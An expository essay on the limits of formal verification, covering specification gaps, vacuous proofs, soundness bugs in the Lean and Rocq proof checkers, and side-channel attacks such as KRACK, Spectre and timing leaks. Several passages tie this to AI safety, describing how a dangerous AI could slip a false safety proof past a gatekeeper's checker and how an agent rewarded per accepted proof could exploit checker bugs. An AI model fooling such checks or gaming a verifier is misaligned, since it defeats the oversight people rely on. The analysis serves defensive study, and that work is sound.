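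The theorem covers only single-threaded programs that contain all their code in one file. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists the risks that the theorem does not cover, including interactions between threads, code that a program loads while running, and hardware faults. Most phones and laptops don't use RISC-V processors, so they run a different compiled version of the same library.

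The project proved more about a few programs than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard. Some of the fuzz harnesses also check that data is unchanged after compression and decompression, and the theorem covers that property for those harnesses.

### Signal's encryption code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, which uses AI agents to prove properties of software. Its first subject was libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proofs run to about 6.5 million lines in the proof language Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify the security properties and describe how the machine works.

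The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. About 1.2 million lines of Lean establish the mathematical argument for the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect it to the individual instructions of the compiled library. The agents flagged 1 percent of the codebase for people to examine.

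The theorems cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key even if one is offline, and the Triple Ratchet keeps replacing the keys during a conversation. Suppose an attacker copies the keys from someone's phone on Tuesday and then loses access. Monday's messages should stay secret because the phone has deleted the keys that encrypted them. Later messages should become secret again once the two phones have exchanged fresh secrets that the attacker doesn't have. Properties like these are much harder to state than the absence of crashes, because the specification has to define what the attacker can see and do.

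The proof assumes how the low-level cryptographic functions behave, so it doesn't rule out bugs in them. It also doesn't cover the whole Signal app, every phone or every configuration. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but a proof about one compiled library doesn't automatically extend to another company's code. Tom's Hardware's conclusion that Signal is safe is too strong, because spyware could read messages from a phone's screen even if every theorem about libsignal is true.

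### How much effort AI saves

DeepMind's four weeks on part of the Signal protocol can't be compared directly with seL4's 20 person-years, because four weeks is the calendar time taken by a team and a large number of agents, not the total labor. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that DeepMind did not disclose the cost. DeepMind also had help from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation.

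Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports a closer comparison. A proof about the part of a compiler that checks how programs use references took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it. Coding agents also moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks (*CompCert4Lean*, 2026), but unlike Leroy, they had a finished proof to follow.

A project closer to seL4 is the verification of xv6, a small operating system. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. The original seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 per line of code. The xv6 proof is longer partly because it extends to the bytes of the compiled kernel.

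The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the RISC-V model it used for verification. The world model was therefore wrong too, even though it described a processor with a published design. Even when proofs are easy to produce, the model and the specification still need checking, and they may become the main source of errors.

### Bugs at the edges of a proof

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and exchange messages. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other programs, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

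One of these proofs assumed that the network would never deliver the same packet twice. Real networks sometimes do, and the connecting code didn't filter out duplicates, so a repeated packet could make the stored data inconsistent. Another system's specification didn't require it to carry out each client's request exactly once.

A test in April 2026 had a similar result. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean. One of its theorems is that decompressing a compressed file smaller than 1 GB always returns the original. The blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it search for bugs (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). After about 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the program's own code, but had found two bugs in code the proofs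 didn't cover.

The first bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte archive could list a file's size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the listed size, and crashed.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. A 64-bit computer can only store numbers up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger results start again from zero. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into them. The runtime is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, so this bug affected more than lean-zip.

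This is good evidence that verification works where people apply it. But an attacker can target any part of a program, proved or not, and could have used either bug.

A proof about source code also may not cover the process that builds the running program. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports 22 theorems about C functions in liblzma, a widely used compression library. In 2024 developers discovered a backdoor hidden in the library's build process. Theorems about the original C functions would have remained true while the build added malicious code. The projects by Anthropic and DeepMind avoid this problem for the compiled programs they verified, because their theorems are about the machine instructions.

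### Theorems that cover too little

Lim and colleagues argue that fuzz harnesses make poor specifications because a typical harness calls a library's functions in one fixed order. They construct a small library whose three functions open, read and close a data stream. The read function should stop at the end of the stream, but it compares the requested length with the stream's total length instead of the length remaining.

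The harness opens the stream, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. A single read from the beginning can't go past the end, because the stream's total length equals the number of bytes remaining, so the theorem is true for every input up to 64 MB. But if another program opens a stream of 64 bytes and requests 40 bytes twice, the second request passes the check because 40 is less than 64, although only 24 bytes remain. The function then reads 16 bytes beyond the end, which might contain a password.

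The example is artificial, and some real harnesses cover more. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude found a bug that depended on the order of file operations. The logical point still holds, because a label such as "verified library" suggests a guarantee for every program that uses the library.

Lim and colleagues propose a verification harness that treats its input as a list of instructions and can call a library's functions in any permitted order. It must exclude forbidden orders, such as reading from a stream after closing it, because a resulting crash would be the caller's fault. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries. Proving the theorems is harder, because the prover has to consider call sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

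When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that worked against nearly every Wi-Fi device without violating either property.

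The attack uses a rule for lost messages:

- The device installs the key when it receives the third message, and replies with the fourth.
- The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point sends the third one again.
- The device installs the same key again and resets its packet counter to the starting value.
- The device now encrypts new packets with combinations of key and counter that it has already used.

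The key and the counter determine a stream of digits that the device combines with each message, and this stream must never repeat. Combining two binary digits gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the device uses the stream 1010 twice, the message 0110 becomes 1100 and the message 0011 becomes 1001. An attacker who combines the two encrypted messages cancels out the stream and gets 0101. If the attacker can guess that the first message was 0110, combining it with 0101 reveals the second, 0011, without revealing the key.

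The proof's model contained the messages but not the moment when a device installs the key. The proof treated the key's secrecy as a reasonable stand-in for the traffic's secrecy, but a secret key does not guarantee that nobody can read the traffic. Because Vanhoef and Piessens had already found the attack, Cas Cremers and colleagues knew what to add to the model. In 2020 they published a more detailed model that included the counters, and proved that the corrected protocol resists the attack.

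### Vacuous proofs

In a vacuous proof, every step is valid, but the theorem is useless because its conditions can never be met or its conclusion places no requirement on the system. Suppose an engineer proves that the cart from the first section is safe if it starts at cell 0, its sensor shows the true position, and the sensor reads 3 at the start. No cart can meet all three conditions. Since any conclusion follows from a contradiction, the engineer could prove the same theorem about a controller that always drives forward. An entry in a circuit challenge in July 2026 reportedly won by using a condition that could not be satisfied.

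A contradictory condition like this is easy to miss if its parts are hundreds of lines apart. Automated search can also easily produce one, because an agent that may choose the conditions as well as the proof can prove anything from contradictory conditions.

A requirement can look sensible but rule nothing out. Suppose a Lean specification for a car requires that the speed limit minus the speed is never less than zero. If the engineer has declared both as natural numbers, subtraction in Lean cannot give a negative result, so 30 − 50 evaluates to 0 and the requirement is true at any speed.

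### From English to logic

If AI systems write the proofs, people might also want them to write the specifications from plain English descriptions. A proof language automatically rejects a statement that breaks its grammar, so a model can retry until the syntax is right. There is no comparable check that the statement means what the person wanted, because that is recorded only in the English description.

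A model might translate the requirement "there is an emergency stop that works" as "there is an object such that, if it is an emergency stop, it works". This is grammatical and resembles the correct translation of "every emergency stop works", but any chair makes it true, because a chair is not an emergency stop. The correct translation is "there is an object that is an emergency stop and works".

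In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found that a language model perfectly translated 25.3 percent of a set of competition problems into a formal language. A summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on DeepMind's earlier system AlphaProof, reports that its translator succeeded on the first attempt 60 percent of the time. This was good enough for training, because AlphaProof could still practise on mistranslated problems. A safety specification would need more accurate translation, because a proof of the wrong statement provides false confidence.

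Thanh Le-Cong, Bach Le and Toby Murray found in 2025 that language models could infer specifications for simple code but struggled with more complex structures, especially loops. Today's models are more capable than those in these tests, so the figures are probably out of date. It is still hard to check that a specification means what was intended, and as models improve, reviewers may find their errors harder to notice.

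### Ways to check a specification

A useful way to test a specification is to plant a bug in the program. If the theorem can still be proved, it doesn't cover that fault. DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases AlphaProof Code proved that the resulting code was insecure. This makes it very unlikely that the specifications are vacuous. But two bugs are a small sample, and the method can only test for faults that somebody has thought of, so nobody would have used it to test for KRACK before 2017.

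Engineers can also check that a theorem's conditions can all hold at once by finding an example that meets them. No such example exists for the cart with the contradictory sensor, so the search would expose the mistake. The check takes little effort and is worth doing every time. It would not have helped with the three-function library, whose harness runs but covers too few cases. *DafnyCert* (2026) addresses this second problem by certifying how strong a specification is.

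Researchers can test a specification of existing software against that software. In the project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one, according to OpenNET. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. This kind of test works only if a trusted version of the program already exists.

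Human review is still necessary, but good design can make it manageable. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts its main theorems, and the definitions needed to state them, in one file of 170 lines. A tool called comparator confirms that the long proof establishes exactly those statements, even if someone wrote the proof to deceive. A reader then has to check only the 170 lines and the standard library of mathematics they build on. Reviewing Signal's 26,000 trusted lines is a much larger task, and the review could miss an error.

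Reviewers also need to know what a project has assumed. In Lean, a programmer can declare any statement an axiom, and the kernel accepts it without proof. The Ethereum Foundation audited a claim that the circuits of SP1, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly, had been verified. The audit lists the axioms and other assumptions, including that some lookup tables are correct and that the mechanism connecting the separate circuits is correct.

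### Why "does not crash" is easier to specify than "does no harm"

A crash is an event inside the computer. The processor and the operating system already define it, it happens at a definite moment, and everyone agrees on whether it happened. The definition is the same for an image decoder and an XML parser, so Anthropic and Theorem could generate their specifications automatically, without anyone having to know what the libraries were for.

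To prove that software conforms to a standard, someone must translate the standard into a formal specification. Proving secrecy also requires a model of an attacker, and the Wi-Fi proof shows that experts can leave out the part of the system that matters. Even so, a specification of secrecy can be written entirely in terms of messages, keys and computers. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that people must write such specifications before any AI can prove that software meets them, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

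Harm occurs outside the computer, so Signal can deliver a blackmailer's threat in complete secrecy while all of DeepMind's theorems remain true. To forbid the threat, a specification would have to distinguish it from the same words in a novel, and that distinction depends on who sent the words and why. Many harms also appear only after the program has finished, and some are worth accepting, as when a drug with side effects saves a life. A definition of harm therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and weigh one person's interests against another's.

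Preventing crashes can conflict with preventing harm. If a medical pump's software detects an impossible dose, stopping may be much safer than continuing, but a program proved never to stop early would continue.

In AI safety, formal verification is better suited to specifications of what an AI can access than to specifications of what its actions will lead to. "No program in the sandbox opens a network connection" is a similar kind of property to "does not crash", because the operating system can define a connection and detect every attempt to open one. Current methods could plausibly prove such a property for a carefully designed sandbox, but they offer no comparable way to prove that the answers people take out of the sandbox will do no harm.

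## Errors in proofs and in proof checkers

In most of the failures so far, the proof was valid and the error was in the model, the specification or the code around it. But proofs can also be wrong, even after expert review and publication.

In *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (2007), Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues proposed a way for the routers along an internet path to add their signatures, one after another, to a single short signature. They supported it with a reduction like Rabin's, in which anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a mathematical problem. The problem was new, so they also argued that it is hard for any attacker who uses only the basic operations of the underlying algebra.

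Two years later, Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009), in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, showed that anyone with two of a signer's signatures can forge that signer's signature on any message. The forgery needs little more than school algebra. With a single signer, the signature on a message with number *m* consists of *mrU* + *S*, *rV* + *S*, and *r*, where *S* is the signer's secret, *r* is a fresh random number, and *U* and *V* are fixed. The scheme hides all these numbers by using them as exponents, which prevents people from reading *S* from a signature but still lets them add the hidden numbers together or multiply them by known ones.

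Suppose an attacker has signatures on messages 3 and 6, which used the random numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂.

1. Dividing the first part of each signature by its message number gives *r*₁*U* + *S*/3 and *r*₂*U* + *S*/6.
2. The average of these is *rU* + *S*/4, where *r* is the average of *r*₁ and *r*₂.
3. Multiplying by 4 gives 4*rU* + *S*, the first part of a signature on message 4.
4. Averaging the other two parts gives *rV* + *S* and *r*, which completes the forgery.

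A weighted average gives a signature on any other message. The claim that the problem is hard was false, though Hwang and colleagues found no fault in the reduction. Their attack uses only the basic operations, so the argument that no such attack exists must have contained an error. Boldyreva and colleagues withdrew the scheme and published a corrected one, with a new assumption and a revised proof.

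Nobody knows how often published proofs are wrong. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects anecdotes on the question, cites estimates from about 1 percent of papers to perhaps half of new proofs. More surprisingly, it finds that theorems usually hold even when their proofs are wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd, for example, spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems.

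Mathematicians seem to have a good sense of which statements are true, even when their proofs have gaps. That sense didn't protect the signature scheme, and it would be unwise to rely on it in AI safety, where people have little experience with the systems that the theorems describe.

### The kernel and the proof of "false"

A proof checker replaces the referee's judgement with a program. In Lean and Rocq, the trusted part is the kernel, a small piece of code that checks every step of the finished proof, whoever or whatever found it. The textbook chapter *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* warns that this design does not guarantee soundness, because one wrong rule in the kernel is enough to break it.

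One wrong rule does so much damage because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose a checker has accepted both "the cart is in cell 8" and "the cart is not in cell 8". An "or" statement needs only one true half, so the first statement implies "the cart is in cell 8, or this AI is harmless". The second statement rules out the cart being in cell 8, so the AI must be harmless. The same two steps would also prove that the AI is dangerous. In Lean, the statement called False should have no proof, and anyone who gets the kernel to accept one can then prove anything, so a bug in even an obscure part of the kernel threatens every theorem.

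### Two bugs and the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure eventually turns every positive whole number into 1: halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is famously hard to prove.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean that he had produced with the help of AI. It had no missing steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. The disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, according to the Lean developers' explanation, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

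The bug in Lean concerned data types that contain other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. To check such a definition, the kernel replaces the inner type ("list of trees") with a temporary type. Some types have a phantom parameter, which nothing inside the type refers to. When the kernel built the temporary type, it dropped what the programmer had written for that parameter without checking it. Someone could write nonsense there and use it to prove False.

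Nanoda did check that position, but it had a different flaw. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type. The disproof put such an expression in the position that Lean's kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the flaw in nanoda, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the bug in Lean.

On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers, who had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that AI models had recently become good enough to find this kind of bug.

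A mathematician was very unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, because Lean normally checks a definition before it reaches the kernel, and that check would have caught the invalid definition. To bypass the check, an attacker needs a metaprogram, code that runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions directly to the kernel. But according to the release notes for the fix, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), the attack worked even against comparator, which is meant to withstand deceptive proofs.

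Six days earlier the developers had fixed another, less serious kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

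In August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) listed twelve fixes. Five repair soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth may do so. Two of the five bugs could let a false theorem past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Three of the twelve fixes concern types nested inside other types, which are convenient for programmers but complicate the kernel. A checker for safety proofs might do better with a simpler language that has fewer such features, even if its proofs were longer.

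### Seven proofs of "false" in Rocq

Other proof checkers have the same problem. In March 2026 a researcher using Claude found seven ways to prove "false" in Rocq, whose kernel also checked the 180 million lines of proofs that Claude wrote in Anthropic's project with Theorem. These bugs don't show that any of those proofs is wrong, because a bug invalidates only the proofs that use it. But an agent rewarded for every accepted proof could earn reward by using such a bug, just as it could by rewriting a program to exit immediately, even without intending to deceive.

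### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles took years to prove it, and Anthropic's version in Lean has 13 million lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026 by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a purported proof short enough to fit in a screenshot.

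The trick works because Lean can calculate in two ways. It can follow a function's logical definition, or it can compile the function, run it as machine code and accept the answer. The Trail of Bits proof extracts one byte of a text at an extremely large position. By the logical definition, the result is empty, but the compiled code returned the entire text. Lean therefore accepted a proof that an empty text is the same as a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction.

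The error was in the compiled code, not in Lean's kernel. When a proof relies on compiled code, it in effect depends on the compiler being correct. Lean records the result as an extra axiom, which appears next to the three standard ones when anyone lists the theorem's axioms. The proof would therefore have misled only readers who relied on the check marks on the screen.

Trail of Bits found the problem while testing GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers fixed the unsafe memory access in about three hours and the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code in five days.

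### Checking a proof that nobody can read

Each of these cases has a defence, and reviewers recently used all of these defences on one proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day later.

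They first exported the proof as inert data and checked it separately from Alpöge's files, so that no metaprogram could interfere with the kernel. This defeats attacks like the one Hulin found, but it would not have stopped Kumar's disproof, because the nonsense was in the exported data.

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) describes further checks by a reviewer named Sutherland. He found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it neither relies on a compiler trick like the Fermat one nor assumes the hypothesis. He also confirmed that the theorem is about the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it.

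That last check matters because Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that the claim correctly states the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts can settle this by reading a short definition.

A related mismatch turned up in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released a paper with a proof in Lean, and a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, no machine had checked the argument that mathematicians studied in the paper.

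### How much a second checker adds

The Riemann proof passed Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, including nanoda and lean4lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for using several checkers, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

If two checkers each accept a faulty proof with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, both accept it with probability *p*². For example, if *p* is one in a thousand, the chance that both accept it is one in a million.

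Separate checkers can share mistakes, however. Lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel in July because its handling of the relevant types was translated from the kernel's, so it could not serve as an independent check on that point.

The calculation also assumes that faulty proofs arrive at random. An attacker who submitted faulty proofs at random would need about a million attempts to get past both checkers. But an attacker who can test each checker separately might find a bug in the first after about a thousand attempts and a bug in the second after another thousand, then write a single proof that exploits both. That takes about 2,000 attempts, and a third checker would add only another thousand. Kumar's disproof combined two bugs in this way.

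Some pairs of bugs cannot be combined, because each checker must also accept the part of the proof that exploits the other's bug. Lean's developers still recommend independent checkers, because the July attack needed two distinct bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. A second checker does help, but against a capable attacker it helps much less than *p*² suggests.

A more ambitious defence is to verify the checker. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Mint goes too far in presenting this as an answer to worries about Lean's underlying logic, because by Gödel's second theorem, a guarantee of this kind has to assume something that the logic itself can't prove. The formal proofs are more valuable against programming errors, which caused all the problems in July. Even then,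 users have to trust the checker that checked these proofs and the compiler that turned the verified program into machine code.

### Compared with human review

People cannot realistically review proofs of this size themselves. The machine-written draft of the Riemann proof is more than 250,000 pages long, so one person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years. Con-leche checked the Lean version in about three minutes, and nanoda took about 28 minutes.

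According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within five days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the main argument in 15 steps. By December 1 no serious error had been documented, but nobody had yet completed an independent human review of the whole proof.

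On proofs written in good faith, proof checkers have a much better record than human authors and referees. People or their AIs found the checker bugs described here by looking for weaknesses or building proofs to exploit them, whereas human authors and referees let errors through while trying to get things right. Checker errors are also much easier to repair, because a corrected kernel can automatically recheck every existing proof. By contrast, the signature scheme stood for two years before anyone published an attack, and when one referee turns out to have been careless, someone still has to re-examine the other papers that referee approved.

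Tegmark and Omohundro's case for provable safety relies on the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. But a dangerous AI that needs a gatekeeper's permission to act only has to find a false theorem that the gatekeeper's proof checker will accept, and current models can already help people do this. Mathematicians who accepted the Collatz disproof on July 25 could have withdrawn their acceptance three days later, but a gatekeeper that accepted a false proof of safety might not be able to undo what it had allowed.

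## Side channels: attacks through what the model leaves out

A gatekeeper with a flawless proof checker would still be vulnerable to attacks that its world model leaves out. A typical security theorem states that no attacker can learn a secret or change protected data, but it covers only the attacker's actions and observations that the model includes. A side channel is a physical or indirect route for information or influence that the model omits, such as a program's running time, so an attack through one doesn't contradict the theorem.

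### Two runs that look the same

The usual formal definition of keeping a secret is non-interference. It compares two runs of a system that start out identical except for the secret. If the runs always look the same to an outside observer, the observer learns nothing about the secret. In symbols, for all secrets *s* and *s*′ and every public input *x*:

Obs(*s*, *x*) = Obs(*s*′, *x*)

Here Obs is everything the observer sees during a run, and whoever writes the model decides what that includes.

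Suppose a program checks guesses against a secret 16-byte code, where each byte has 256 possible values. It compares each guess with the code from left to right and stops at the first wrong byte. Its answer has to depend on the secret, so the definition can require two runs to look the same only when they give the same answer. If Obs contains only the answer, "yes" or "no", the program meets this definition automatically. An attacker who sees only the answer has to try whole codes, and there are 256¹⁶ of them, or about 3 × 10³⁸. At a trillion guesses per second, trying them all would take about ten billion billion years.

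An attacker with a precise clock needs far fewer guesses. A guess with the wrong first byte fails slightly sooner than one with the right first byte. The attacker tries all 256 values of the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest, and repeats this for each byte up to the last, which is right when the program answers "yes". The attack takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

Non-interference fails for the same program if Obs also includes the number of comparisons. Suppose a guess differs from one code in the first byte and from another code only in the ninth. The program answers "no" both times, but after one comparison in the first case and nine in the second.

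Noise in real timing measurements slows the attacker down but doesn't close the channel. If a correct byte adds one nanosecond and independent random delays vary by about 100 nanoseconds, the average of a million measurements is accurate to about a tenth of a nanosecond.

### Clocks, power and error messages

Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that timing can reveal the secret keys of RSA and other cryptographic systems. A common way to compute with an RSA key is to go through its binary digits in order, squaring a number for every digit and doing an extra multiplication if the digit is 1. How long each multiplication takes depends on the numbers involved, so an attacker who times many operations on known messages can work out which multiplications took place and recover the key.

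In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun extracted keys from measurements of power consumption. A chip's power draw varies slightly with the data it processes, and statistics over many measurements reveal the variation. A reduction like Rabin's doesn't cover either attack, because the attacker in the theorem sees only numbers.

Daniel Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack, which MIRI cites as an example of a gap in formal security requirements, used only a server's error messages. The software padded every message before encrypting it, so a valid message always began the same way. If a decrypted message began differently, the server reported an error. RSA also lets anyone multiply an encrypted message by a chosen number without knowing the message.

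In a toy version, all arithmetic is modulo 1,000 and valid messages are the numbers from 200 to 299. The attacker intercepts an encrypted valid message *m*, multiplies the hidden message by 5 without decrypting it, and sends the result to the server. If the server reports no error, 5*m* modulo 1,000 is between 200 and 299, so *m* must be between 240 and 259. This reply cuts the candidates from 100 to 20. Replies for other multipliers narrow them further, until the attacker can reconstruct *m* even though the server never reveals a decrypted message.

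### Changing memory without writing to it

Side channels can also carry influence into a system. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells, including cells the program has no permission to change. Omohundro notes that the problem has worsened as manufacturers have packed memory more densely, and that attackers are beating the existing defences.

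A proof that a program can't alter protected data normally assumes that memory changes only when something writes to it. But bits can also flip by accident. *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's list of the assumptions behind its kernel proofs, acknowledges that the proofs don't apply if a cosmic ray changes memory. An engineer can measure how often such accidents cause failures and decide whether the rate is low enough, but that rate is of little use once an attacker can cause the failure deliberately.

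### What seL4's proof assumed, and Spectre

The 2009 proof about the seL4 kernel showed that its code matches its specification, but did not show that the kernel prevents information leaks. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, then proved a form of non-interference for the code. The kernel divides a computer into partitions that take fixed turns on the processor. The threat model assumes that every program is malicious, that the programs cooperate, and that the attacker knows all the code. Under the theorem, if two states of the computer differ only in places from which a partition *p* may not receive information, the contents of *p* are the same in both after any number of steps.

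The proof exposed several channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, a capability is a token that grants access to an object, and the kernel deletes the object when its last capability disappears. A program that gave up its capability could therefore find out whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each shared capability where no partition can reach it.

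The theorem assumed a single processor core and correct hardware, compiler, assembly code, and start-up code. It also excluded devices that access memory directly. The model did not represent time in detail, and Murray and colleagues warned that timing channels certainly existed, including some through shared caches.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) describe how two programs can communicate through a cache even if they share no other memory. The receiver fills the cache with its own data, lets the sender run, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the sender used.

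Spectre, made public by researchers in 2018, makes non-malicious programs act as the sender. Suppose a program checks that *i* is a valid position in a table, looks up item *i*, and uses that item to choose one of 256 places in a second table.

- The attacker requests valid positions many times, so the processor's predictor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
- The attacker then requests a position far outside the first table, where a secret byte is stored.
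- To save time, the processor runs ahead before the check has finished. It reads the secret byte and loads the corresponding place in the second table.
- The check fails and the processor cancels the results, but the loaded data stays in the cache.
- The attacker times access to all 256 places. The fast one gives the value of the secret byte.

Spectre did not refute seL4's theorem, because the model behind the theorem includes neither the cancelled instructions nor the timing. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumption that the hardware model captures all relevant channels, and adds, "We know this not to be the case." The guarantee that secrets don't leak therefore holds only for the channels in the model. Readers of the 2013 paper knew in general that some channels were missing, but they couldn't have learned from the caveat that harmless code could leak secrets through them.

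### Adding the channel to the model

The standard repair is to add the channel to Obs and prove the theorem again. For the 16-byte code, the program can compare all 16 bytes every time and combine the results only at the end. The new model lets the attacker observe which instructions run and which memory addresses they use, and the new theorem is that neither depends on the secret. Programmers call code with this property constant-time.

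A proof that a program's running time doesn't depend on secret data still assumes that running time depends only on what the model includes. Some processors take longer to multiply or divide some numbers than others. A compiler might also turn a program that always runs to the end into one that stops early, since both versions give the same answers. A proof that the compiler preserves a program's answers doesn't rule this out.

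Constant-time code also depends on the cooperation of whoever writes the program. If the program inside a partition is trying to leak a secret, the operating system has to stop it. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed a way to do this and built it into an experimental version of seL4:

- The large caches are split, so that each partition has its own region.
- The kernel resets the small caches and other internal processor state at every switch between partitions.
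- The reset itself takes longer when the outgoing program has changed more data, so the kernel always waits until the slowest possible reset would have finished.

Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, pointed out that seL4's existing verification had no concept of time. Their proposal doesn't need one, because if a partition can't affect any of the stored state that determines another partition's speed, it can't send a message by changing that speed.

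The proof is still difficult because nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact order in which a modern processor accesses memory. Buckley and colleagues therefore track the set of all addresses that a partition might use. If that set stays within the partition's own region, their theorem covers every possible order of accesses. The theorem assumes that the hardware meets a list of requirements.

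They also tested the defence on a processor with a special reset instruction. When two partitions shared one copy of the kernel, a malicious program could leak about 0.0096 bits per measurement. At that rate, leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 13,000 measurements. With a separate copy for each partition, the leak was indistinguishable from noise.

Formalising the defence exposed a mistake in it. Ge and colleagues had tried to hide how the kernel used some shared data by loading all of it into the cache at each switch. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary reads can't reliably put a cache into a known state unless one knows its rule for discarding old data, which manufacturers generally don't disclose. The developers had believed that the earlier fix worked, so this is a good argument for adding channels to the model.

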